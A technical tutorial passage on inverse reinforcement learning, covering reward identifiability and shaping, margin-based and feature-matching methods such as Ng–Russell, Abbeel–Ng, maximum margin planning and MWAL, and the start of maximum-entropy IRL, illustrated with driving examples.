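Suppose a driver starts at a junction where exit $a$ leads to road X and exit $b$ leads to road Y, and either road takes her home. She gets a reward of 2 for leaving X at its far end, 1 for leaving Y, and nothing for taking either exit. The trip always ends, so we can set $\gamma = 1$. Her total reward is then 2 if she takes exit $a$ and 1 if she takes exit $b$. An optimal driver takes $a$, and a softmax driver takes it on 73% of her trips.

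Shaping the reward with $h(X) = 2$, $h(Y) = 1$, and $h = 0$ at the start and at home gives a reward of 2 for exit $a$, 1 for exit $b$ and nothing later. The total for each route is the same as before, and so is her behaviour. But the shaped reward attributes her choice to a liking for exit $a$, perhaps because it is an easier turn, when she actually likes road X.

Then the council rebuilds the junction so that $a$ leads to Y and $b$ leads to X. Under the true reward, $b$ is now worth 2 and $a$ is worth 1. The optimal driver switches to $b$, and the softmax driver takes $a$ on only 27% of her trips. Under the shaped reward, $a$ is still worth 2. An analyst who inferred that reward therefore predicts that both drivers will behave as before, and observing more trips on the old roads would not have corrected his prediction.

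The prediction fails because the shaped reward is assigned to the exit. The shaping formula averages $h(s')$ over the old transition probabilities, so the shaped reward depends on the old junction. If the analyst had recorded the reward as 2 for arriving at X and 1 for arriving at Y, he could have recalculated it after the rebuilding and predicted correctly. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) write that shaping never changes the optimal policy and "so may be ignored". For the rewards they use, $r(s,a,s')$, which depend on the next state, this remains true when the transitions change, provided $\gamma$ stays the same. But demonstrations from one network don't show whether a driver cares about the exit or about where it leads.

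Rewards that depend on the next state introduce another ambiguity. Suppose an exit leads to X or Y with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for reaching Y doesn't change the exit's expected reward. But if the probability of X rises to 51% and that of Y falls to 49%, the same change raises the exit's expected reward by 20, which could outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate call such changes S′-redistribution. They prove that because of it, no record from one environment can guarantee good predictions if the transition probabilities change even slightly. Shaping also rules out such a guarantee when the discount factor changes, unless actions don't affect the next state.

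These are worst cases over all possible rewards. An algorithm that penalizes large rewards would not add and subtract 1,000, and if the analyst can bound the size of the reward, a small change in the roads can do only limited harm.

### A known reward in each state

The formula of Cao and colleagues has one unknown number per state, so one extra fact per state is enough to settle it. Suppose the analyst knows the reward of one action $a_0$ in every state. Rearranging the formula gives

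$$v(s) = r(s,a_0) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_0)\,v(s').$$

Everything except $v$ is known. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of always taking $a_0$, so it has exactly one solution when $\gamma < 1$. Putting this $v$ back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

The rewards the analyst treats as known have to be correct, though. At the junction, suppose he knows that exit $b$ itself is worth 0, leaving X is worth 2, and leaving Y is worth 1. He then correctly finds that exit $a$ itself is worth 0. If he doesn't know what the roads are worth and sets both to 0 for convenience, he finds that exit $a$ is worth 1. This reward reproduces her old trips exactly, so he can't detect the mistake from them, but it predicts that she will still take $a$ on 73% of her trips after the rebuilding.

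### Restricting the reward

An analyst can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. The driver then cannot prefer exit $a$ for its own sake, so the analyst can infer from the driver's choices at the junction that X is worth 1 more than Y. Adversarial IRL, a later method, relies on the same assumption to separate a reward from its shaping term.

Cao and colleagues show that, for softmax behaviour, a state-only reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if constants are the only functions $v$ whose expected next value, $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$, is the same for every action in each state. With deterministic transitions, this can be checked on the map. Two states are linked if a driver could reach either of them in one step from the same starting state, which may be one of the two. The condition holds if chains of links connect all the states.

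A chessboard on which every move leads to a neighbouring square fails this check, because every move changes the colour of the player's square. An analyst could add $c$ to the reward of every white square and subtract $c/\gamma$ from that of every black one. Visits alternate between the colours, so these changes cancel whatever the player does. If the player may also stay put, links connect the two colours and the ambiguity disappears. The state-only assumption can be false, but then often no state-only reward fits the policy, so the analyst can at least detect the problem.

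Another common restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of a few features. Shaping then creates ambiguity only if some combination of the features is itself a shaping term. Net climb, the metres climbed minus the metres descended, is one such feature. Without discounting, its total is the same on every route from a driver's home to her office, so the weight she puts on it cannot be inferred from her trips. Total metres climbed differs between routes, and its weight is identifiable.

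### Learning from a deadline

A fixed time limit can make it possible to separate immediate from future rewards, even with only one demonstrator. On the last step, she considers only the immediate reward because no rewards follow. One step earlier, she also considers which state she will reach next. Comparing her choices at different times shows how much of an action's value to her comes from later rewards.

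Kim and colleagues (2021) used this to show when a reward that doesn't change over time is identifiable in deterministic problems. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and known terminal rewards. Their general condition is that every state must be possible at the final step, and different action sequences must produce $|S|$ linearly independent vectors of discounted visit counts. They also give simpler sufficient conditions for deterministic problems. For example, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the starting state has an action that leads straight back to it, every state is at most $d$ steps away, and the task lasts at least $d+1$ steps.

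### Demonstrations in more than one environment

At the rebuilt junction, the analyst could simply watch the driver again. Let $e$ be the extra reward of exit $a$ itself over exit $b$, and let $q$ be the extra reward of road X over road Y. With softmax choice,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = e + q \ \text{ before the rebuilding}, \qquad \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = e - q \ \text{ after it}.$$

Her 73% before the rebuilding gives $e + q = 1$, and her 27% afterwards gives $e - q = -1$. Neither equation alone determines both $e$ and $q$, but together they give $e = 0$ and $q = 1$, so she likes the road and doesn't care about the exit.

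Cao and colleagues generalise this to any two environments with the same states, actions and reward, but with different transitions $p_1, p_2$ or discount factors $\gamma_1, \gamma_2$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s') = v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $v_1$ or $v_2$ is constant. The two softmax policies then determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition more intuitively: identification fails if shaping in each environment can turn the true reward into one and the same new reward.

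Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 P^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1.$$

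The matrix has a column for each state in each environment, and its rank must be one less than the number of columns because no behaviour can reveal a constant added to the reward. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, which gave 36 columns, and the rank was the required 35 every time. A grid of 100 squares also met the condition when they changed only the share of moves that go astray, from 20% to 40%.

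Two demonstrators with different discount factors can be enough even in a single environment. A driver with $\gamma = 0.5$ and the true reward from the junction example takes exit $a$ on 62% of her trips before the rebuilding, whereas under the shaped reward she would take it on 73%. The general condition is that the matrix of differences $P_{a_1} - P_{a_i}$, stacked over the other actions, has rank $|S|-1$, which is also the condition under which one demonstrator identifies a state-only reward. In practice the analyst would have to know each driver's discount factor and be sure that the drivers want the same things, which seems harder to arrange than a change in the roads.

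Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the full reward when part of the state, such as the weather or a stock price, evolves independently of everything else. A driver may enjoy sunny days, for example, but she can't influence the weather, so her choices don't reveal that preference. They illustrate the result with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two levels of fluctuation, the matrix has rank 552, short of the 799 required. When they restrict the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and new investment, none of which depends on productivity alone, the corresponding test succeeds and they recover the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

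### Environments that barely differ

The rank test assumes that the analyst knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading the test can be with finite data. Their example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state with probability 75% whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 25%, except that one action in the bad state raises it slightly. The two environments pass the rank test however small that increase is.

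But the agent's actions hardly matter in either environment, so it chooses almost at random in both. The exact negative of the true reward therefore fits its behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state or leave it. With softmax choice, it stays 66% of the time under the true reward but would stay only 36% of the time under the negative reward.

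Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. The shaping terms of each environment form an $|S|$-dimensional subspace of the space of all rewards, and principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. Both subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest angle is always zero. The second-smallest angle is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If it is close to zero, small errors in the estimated policies can turn into large errors in the reward. With two sufficiently different environments and a good enough fit, the inferred reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour under any transitions. For a single environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a similar guarantee only for small changes in the transitions. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's pessimistic result because the guarantee covers only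 rewards from a bounded class.

An analyst who can alter the environment can choose where to collect demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making this choice when the reward is linear in known features. The method first collects demonstrations in every available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method is practical when the environment is easy to change, as in a robotics laboratory that can change an object's weight in seconds, but not when a council would have to rebuild a road junction.

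### Choosing from the feasible set

The analyst often has one set of demonstrations and no way to get more. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose a policy for a new environment. Many methods pick one reward from the feasible set and plan with it, which works well only if that reward happens to be a good one. A cautious method looks for the policy that loses least under the worst feasible reward, but this can be too conservative and is hard to compute. The third method looks for the policy that does best on average over the feasible set.

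Averaging is simpler than it sounds. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over a set of rewards equals its value under the average reward $\bar r$, the centroid of the set:

$$\frac{1}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{R})}\int_{\mathcal{R}} V^\pi(r)\,dr = V^\pi(\bar r).$$

The analyst can therefore plan once, using $\bar r$. But the feasible set is unbounded, so he must first choose a bounded part of it to average over. A natural choice is to limit reward values to between −1 and 1 and treat all the remaining reward functions as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies before anyone has seen a demonstration. Suppose one exit leads to a choice of two roads and another to a single road, and only the three roads carry rewards. Each road is equally likely to be the best of the three, so the first exit is better with probability 2/3.

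Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the bounded region so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share of its volume. They take a similar approach for the two softmax models and derive a formula for the centroid in each case. This is a sensible way to avoid hidden favouritism, but it can't supply the missing information. At the junction, an average that treated the two explanations alike would put half of the driver's preference on exit $a$ and half on road X. After the rebuilding, it would predict that she takes each exit half of the time, but the right answer is 27% for exit $a$. This is closer than the 73% predicted by the shaped reward, but if she had really liked the exit, the prediction would have been too low by the same amount that it is now too high.

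### Predictions that survive

Some predictions are the same for every reward in the feasible set. Suppose the analyst knows a driver's softmax policy at every junction, and the council closes one exit. All the other exits still lead where they used to, so any two feasible rewards still differ only by shaping and predict the same new behaviour. The same is true if the driver starts her trip somewhere else, or if the council adds a toll and the analyst knows how much she dislikes paying it. The predictions can differ when an existing exit starts to lead to a different road. If the driver always chose optimally, they could differ even when an exit closes, because her trips don't reveal her second choice.

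When the transitions do change, Rolland and colleagues show that any reward that fits two demonstrators leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the feasible set any further. One can check this condition by comparing the ranks of two matrices, with no data from the third environment beyond its transition probabilities and discount factor.

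They tested the condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. The agent can't influence the wind, so no number of demonstrators can identify the full reward. After four demonstrators, each with a different distribution of wind directions, adding more did not narrow the set of feasible rewards. A reward inferred from those four produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

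## Margin and feature-matching losses

An analyst who needs a single reward function has to pick one from the feasible set. The earliest IRL algorithms picked the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng instead looked for a policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's.

### The largest gap to the next-best action

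In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's whole policy $\pi$ and all the transition probabilities, and that the reward depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under her policy and $P_a$ the matrix for always taking action $a$. The values of her policy satisfy $V^\pi = r + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, so $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$. Her policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads, on average, to better next states, which means $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state. Substituting for $V^\pi$ gives

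$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\, r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

These conditions are linear in $r$. A network of 100 junctions with four exits each has 300 of them, one for each exit the driver does not take. In a gridworld from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), such conditions rule out every positive feature weight, because an agent that received a positive reward at each step would put off reaching the goal.

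The zero reward also meets the conditions, so Ng and Russell look for the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, added up over all states:

$$\max_r \; \sum_s \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} \left[(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r\right]_s - \lambda \lVert r \rVert_1,$$

subject to the optimality conditions and to $|r(s)| \le R_{\max}$. Without the bound $R_{\max}$, multiplying the reward by ten would make the gap ten times larger, and there would be no best answer. The L1 penalty $\lVert r \rVert_1 = \sum_s |r(s)|$ favours rewards that are zero in most states. One extra variable per state replaces the minimum and another replaces the absolute value, which makes the problem a linear programme. There is no outer loop, because a solver finds the reward in one go.

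Suppose roads X and Y both take a driver home, and she always takes the exit to X. The gap at the junction is $r(X) - r(Y)$, so the programme maximises $r(X) - r(Y) - \lambda(|r(X)| + |r(Y)|)$. For any $\lambda$ below 1, X gets a reward of $R_{\max}$ and Y gets $-R_{\max}$. For any $\lambda$ above 1, both rewards are zero. As with the hinge loss on two roads, her trips determine only which road gets the higher reward. In larger networks, a state's reward can affect the gap at many junctions, so the rewards of different states drop to zero at different values of $\lambda$.

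When the only data are recorded trajectories, as is usual, Ng and Russell use a reward that is linear in features and compare the demonstrator with a growing list of policies, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The list starts with a random policy. The algorithm finds the feature weights that put the demonstrator's estimated value furthest above the values of the listed policies, computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats.

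One of their tests used a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent starts in the lower left corner and tries to reach the upper right, and each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Shaz-5's public reimplementation, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, recovered a reward close to the true one. This test suits the method because the true reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, and the L1 penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states.

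In practice, the analyst often has to estimate the transition probabilities too. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the earlier methods then give no formal guarantee that the demonstrated policy is optimal for the inferred reward under the true transitions. A gap of 0.01 under slightly wrong probabilities may be negative under the right ones. The paper proposes a formulation based on support vector machines, a standard method for separating two groups of points, and proves that it has such a guarantee. In experiments, this formulation also met the true optimality conditions better than the linear programme.

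### Why matching features is enough

Abbeel and Ng wanted a learner that drives as well as the demonstrator, and for that they didn't need her reward. Suppose her true reward is $\theta^{*\top}\phi$ with $\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 \le 1$, her feature expectations are $\mu_E$, and the learner has found a policy $\pi$ with $\lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$. The value of a policy is the product of the weights and its feature expectations, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

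$$\left|\theta^{*\top}\mu(\pi) - \theta^{*\top}\mu_E\right| \le \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 \, \lVert\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

This guarantee holds for every weight vector of length at most 1, so the learner does not need to know the demonstrator's weights. If the features miss part of her reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest resulting error in the reward at any state.

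The projection algorithm looks for a suitable policy by keeping a point $\bar\mu$, the best match so far, and moving it towards the demonstrator's estimated feature expectations $\hat\mu$:

1. Pick any policy and set $\bar\mu$ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to $\theta = \hat\mu - \bar\mu$. If this vector is no longer than $\varepsilon$, stop.
3. Compute the optimal policy for the reward $\theta^\top\phi$, and its feature expectations $\mu$.
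4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest to $\hat\mu$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, then return to step 2.

Each set of weights rewards the features that the demonstrator has more of than the current match, $\bar\mu$. The new policy scores at least as high as the demonstrator under these weights, so the projection in step 4 brings $\bar\mu$ closer to the demonstrator's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng also give a max-margin version, which replaces step 2 with a quadratic programme. Among weights of length at most 1, it finds those that maximise the demonstrator's lead over the best-scoring policy found so far.

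The two-road example shows why the result may be a mixture of policies. With features that count trips on each road, the traveller's 80/20 split gives $\hat\mu = (0.8, 0.2)$. If the algorithm starts with a policy that always takes the slow road, then $\bar\mu = (0, 1)$ and the weights are $(0.8, -0.8)$. The optimal policy for these weights always takes the fast road, with $\mu = (1, 0)$. The nearest point to $\hat\mu$ on the line between $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ is $\hat\mu$ itself, so the algorithm stops with a mixture of 80% the fast-road policy and 20% the slow-road policy.

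The learner can reproduce this point by choosing a policy at random at the start of each trip, taking the fast road with probability 0.8 and the slow road with probability 0.2. But no single reward in the run explains this mixture. The weights $(0.8, -0.8)$ would send the traveller down the fast road every time, the slow road was an arbitrary starting policy, and the final difference $\hat\mu - \bar\mu$ is zero. The last set of weights therefore does not reliably show what the traveller likes.

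With $k$ features, a mixture never needs more than $k+1$ policies. A designer who wants a single policy can inspect them and choose one by hand. At least one performs within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator under the demonstrator's true reward, but the algorithm cannot identify which one.

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds, for features between 0 and 1. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's value with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to record

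$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. This bound is very cautious. For 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, it asks for about 100,000 trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm with the same number of features and the same discount factor on a 128-by-128 grid. They divided the grid into 64 blocks, about a tenth of which carried a reward, and 30% of moves did not go as intended. The learner came close to the demonstrator's performance with a few trajectories. Copying the demonstrator's action in every state she had visited required far more trajectories to do as well. Two other imitation methods used a single rule for each block and never reached the demonstrator's level, because such rules cannot describe her policy.

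In their driving simulator, a car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. One of the two researchers drove in each of five styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on 15 features, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

| Style | Demonstrator's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
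| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.009 |

The learned weights look sensible, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The driver who ignored other cars hit as many as the driver who returned to the road to hit them, yet the collision weight inferred from her driving was close to zero. Other features matched less well, with the nasty driver spending 47% of her time in the middle lane and the learner only 32%.

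### When no single reward fits

The mixture in the two-road example was necessary because the traveller's choices were inconsistent. Suppose a margin method requires the road chosen on each recorded trip to have a reward at least 1 higher than the other road's. Her eight fast trips require $r_{\text{fast}} \ge r_{\text{slow}} + 1$, and her two slow trips require $r_{\text{slow}} \ge r_{\text{fast}} + 1$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \ge 2$, so no reward function satisfies both.

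The same problem arises with any number of features. The feature expectations that policies and their mixtures can produce form a convex set. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) shows that the feature expectations of an optimal policy for nonzero weights always lie on the boundary of this set. Those of a demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes usually lie inside it. For any nonzero weights, some other policy then scores higher than the demonstrator's, so a method that requires the demonstrator to beat every alternative has no solution.

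Margin methods respond by allowing violations at a price. Each demonstration $i$ gets a slack variable $\xi_i \ge 0$, and the analyst solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\xi}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^\top\hat\mu_i + \xi_i \ge \theta^\top\mu(\pi) + \text{margin} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

A solution now always exists. With a margin of 1 and a reward difference of 1 between the roads, the traveller's fast trips need no slack and each slow trip needs a slack of 2. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still presents IRL this way, though it applies the margin and slack to single actions.

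The reply resolves the solvability problem but discards information. Under softmax choice, how often a driver makes slow trips is evidence of how much she cares about speed, but the hinge loss gives the same result whether six or nine of her ten trips are fast. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic method for driving data that are "inherently noisy and imperfect".

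### A margin that grows with disagreement

A fixed margin also requires the demonstrator's route to beat every other route by the same amount, whether the other route differs by one street or runs through a lake. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) instead lets the margin depend on how much the two routes differ. For each demonstration $i$, the analyst chooses a loss $\ell_i(s,a) \ge 0$ for each state-action pair, for example 1 for every map cell that the demonstrator did not visit and 0 for the rest. The loss of a policy, here a route, is the total it accumulates, and the demonstrator's route has to beat every other route by at least that route's loss.

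At the best solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as the worst violation. Substituting this into the objective gives the structured hinge loss,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[\max_{\rho}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\left(\theta^\top\phi_i(s,a) + \ell_i(s,a)\right) - \theta^\top\hat\mu_i\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\rho$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies on map $i$. The maximum is an ordinary planning problem with a modified reward: $\ell_i$ is a bonus for leaving the demonstrator's route. Ratliff and colleagues call this loss-augmented planning. The planner looks for the route that comes closest to beating hers, or beats it by most, once it gets this bonus.

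$L$ is convex, but it has kinks where the best augmented route changes, so the algorithm uses a subgradient, which does the work of a gradient at such points. If $\mu_i^*$ holds the feature expectations of the augmented route, a subgradient is

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\mu_i^* - \hat\mu_i\right) + \lambda\theta.$$

In each round, the algorithm runs the planner on every map, computes $g$, and subtracts a small multiple of it from $\theta$. This raises the weight of features that appear more in the demonstrator's route than in the augmented route, and lowers the weight of those that appear less.

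Suppose a demonstrator crosses a map along ten cells of road and avoids a shortcut over six cells of grass. Counting road and grass cells in that order, her path has features $(10, 0)$ and the shortcut has features $(0, 6)$. The shortcut's loss is 6. With both weights at zero, the augmented planner takes the shortcut, so $g = (-10, 6)$. A step of size 0.1, without the regulariser, gives weights of $(1, -0.6)$. Route planners such as A* need nonnegative cell costs, so the algorithm resets positive weights to zero, leaving $(0, -0.6)$.

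An ordinary planner would already choose the road, since the grass scores −3.6. The augmented planner still prefers the grass, which scores $-3.6 + 6 = 2.4$, so learning continues. After another step the weight on grass is −1.2, the shortcut's augmented score is −1.2, and the road wins by the required margin. (A* would still need a small positive cost for road cells.)

The algorithm converges to the minimum of $L$ if its step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. A small constant step size gets near the minimum faster but then only stays close to it. Ratliff and colleagues also analyse a learner that receives maps one at a time and sees the correct route for each only after planning its own. If some weight vector $\theta^*$ satisfies every margin, and the features in each state have length at most 1, the learner's average loss over $n$ maps is at most $\lVert\theta^*\rVert\sqrt{(1+\ln n)/n}$.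 This bound is $0.24\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ after 100 maps and $0.03\lVert\theta^*\rVert$ after 10,000.

They tested the method on route planning for outdoor robots. From one example route on a satellite image, the learner learned to stay on roads. From a different example, it learned to keep under the trees. In both cases it applied the preference to a part of the map not used in training. On a second map, made with a helicopter-mounted laser scanner, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the next move directly. The classifier was right on 70% to 85% of single moves, but its complete routes were poor. A model trained on hand-labelled costs also did worse than their method, although it had much more explicit information.

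Maximum margin planning can learn from many maps with different starting points and goals, which Ratliff and colleagues count as an advantage over feature matching. But it does not guarantee performance under the demonstrator's own reward. It is designed to reproduce her routes, and Ratliff and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether a true reward exists. The analyst's choice of loss also matters. Without the regulariser, doubling every loss doubles the weights needed to satisfy the margins.

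The method also needs good features, since the reward is a weighted sum of them. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) reduce this dependence by training simple classifiers or regressions as the algorithm runs and adding them as new features. Neu and Szepesvári show that the projection algorithm, a feature-matching method, is a special case of maximum margin planning.

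### Playing against the worst reward

Feature matching guarantees that the learner will be neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator, so a learner that matches a bad driver's features also drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by using the analyst's knowledge, which is often available, of which features are good and which are bad. The analyst defines each feature so that more of it is better, for example "distance from other cars" instead of "closeness". The true weights are then non-negative, and the analyst can scale them to add up to 1.

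Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies $\psi$, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst relative to the demonstrator:

$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_\theta \; \theta^\top\left(\mu(\psi) - \mu_E\right).$$

The game's value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights there is an optimal policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator. It can be positive. Suppose routes score between 0 and 1 on saving time and on saving money. The motorway scores $(1, 0)$, the back road $(0, 1)$, and the ring road, which the demonstrator always takes, $(0.4, 0.4)$. A learner that splits its trips evenly between the motorway and the back road averages $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is 0.1 better than the ring road under every permitted reward. No mixture guarantees a larger improvement, so $v^* = 0.1$.

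The projection algorithm is not given the signs of the weights. If it starts from the motorway, it next tries the back road, then arrives at weights of $(-0.1, -0.1)$ and copies the ring road exactly. These weights imply that the driver dislikes saving time and money.

There are too many policies to write out the whole game, so Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative weights algorithm called MWAL. It starts with equal weights on all $k$ features. In each round, it computes the optimal policy for the current weights and compares that policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. It then multiplies each weight by $\beta^{G_j}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here $\beta$ is a constant below 1 and $G_j$ increases with the learner's lead over the demonstrator on feature $j$, so weight moves to the features on which the learner does worst. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns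 a mixture that uses each round's policy with probability $1/T$.

With enough rounds and trajectories, the learner's value is, with high probability, at least the demonstrator's value plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, compared with $k \ln k$ in the projection algorithm's bound. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies $\ln k$ by 3 and $k \ln k$ by 300. Each round takes about the same amount of computation in both algorithms, since both solve a planning problem.

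Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a driving simulator modelled on Abbeel and Ng's, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
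| Projection, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast demonstrator drove at top speed, so a learner that slowed down would do worse than the demonstrator under a reward that depended only on speed. MWAL kept the same speed and cut collisions by more than half. The bad demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. MWAL did much better than she did, but it got the same results with no demonstrator at all. The improvement therefore came from the signs of the features, and her driving had no visible effect.

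If a sign is wrong, the learner will do the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. An analyst who is unsure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. If he does this for every feature, $v^*$ falls to zero and MWAL imitates the demonstrator, as projection does. Missing features are also a risk. The ring road driver may enjoy a view that no feature records, and the learner would then give up the view to save time and money, which she cares about less. Syed and Schapire's error bound grows by $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ if the features represent the reward with an error of up to $\varepsilon_R$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.05 per step can reduce the value achieved by one unit.

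Like the projection algorithm, MWAL returns a mixture of policies. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (2008) instead turns the problem into one linear programme that produces a single policy, which may choose actions randomly in each state. In the paper's experiments, an off-the-shelf solver found this policy up to a hundred times faster than existing methods did.

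## Maximum-entropy and likelihood losses

Many policies can have the same feature expectations. Suppose two roads to the office take 25 minutes each, a third takes 35, and a driver's trips average 27 minutes. Any policy that uses the slow road on 20% of trips matches her average, however it divides the other 80% between the fast roads. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns the first matching policy it finds. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the matching policy with the greatest entropy, which takes each fast road on 40% of trips. Their method produces a single policy, rather than a mixture of policies, and a reward function that explains it. Gleave and Toyer call a later form of the method the most popular formulation of IRL.

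### Why the most random match

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is. In 1957 Edwin Jaynes argued that a forecaster should pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other distribution adds information that the facts don't contain.

The maximum-entropy forecast also has the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the forecaster's loss on each trip is minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to the road the driver took. With the maximum-entropy forecast of 40%, 40% and 20%, his average loss is 1.05 however she divides her fast trips between the two fast roads. With a forecast of 60%, 20% and 20%, it is 0.73 if she always prefers the first fast road and 1.61 if she always prefers the second. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) proves that the result also holds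 for sequences of decisions in which a person learns more as she goes along. An analyst can therefore use the method without believing that the driver picks roads at random.

For sequences, the right quantity is the causal entropy,

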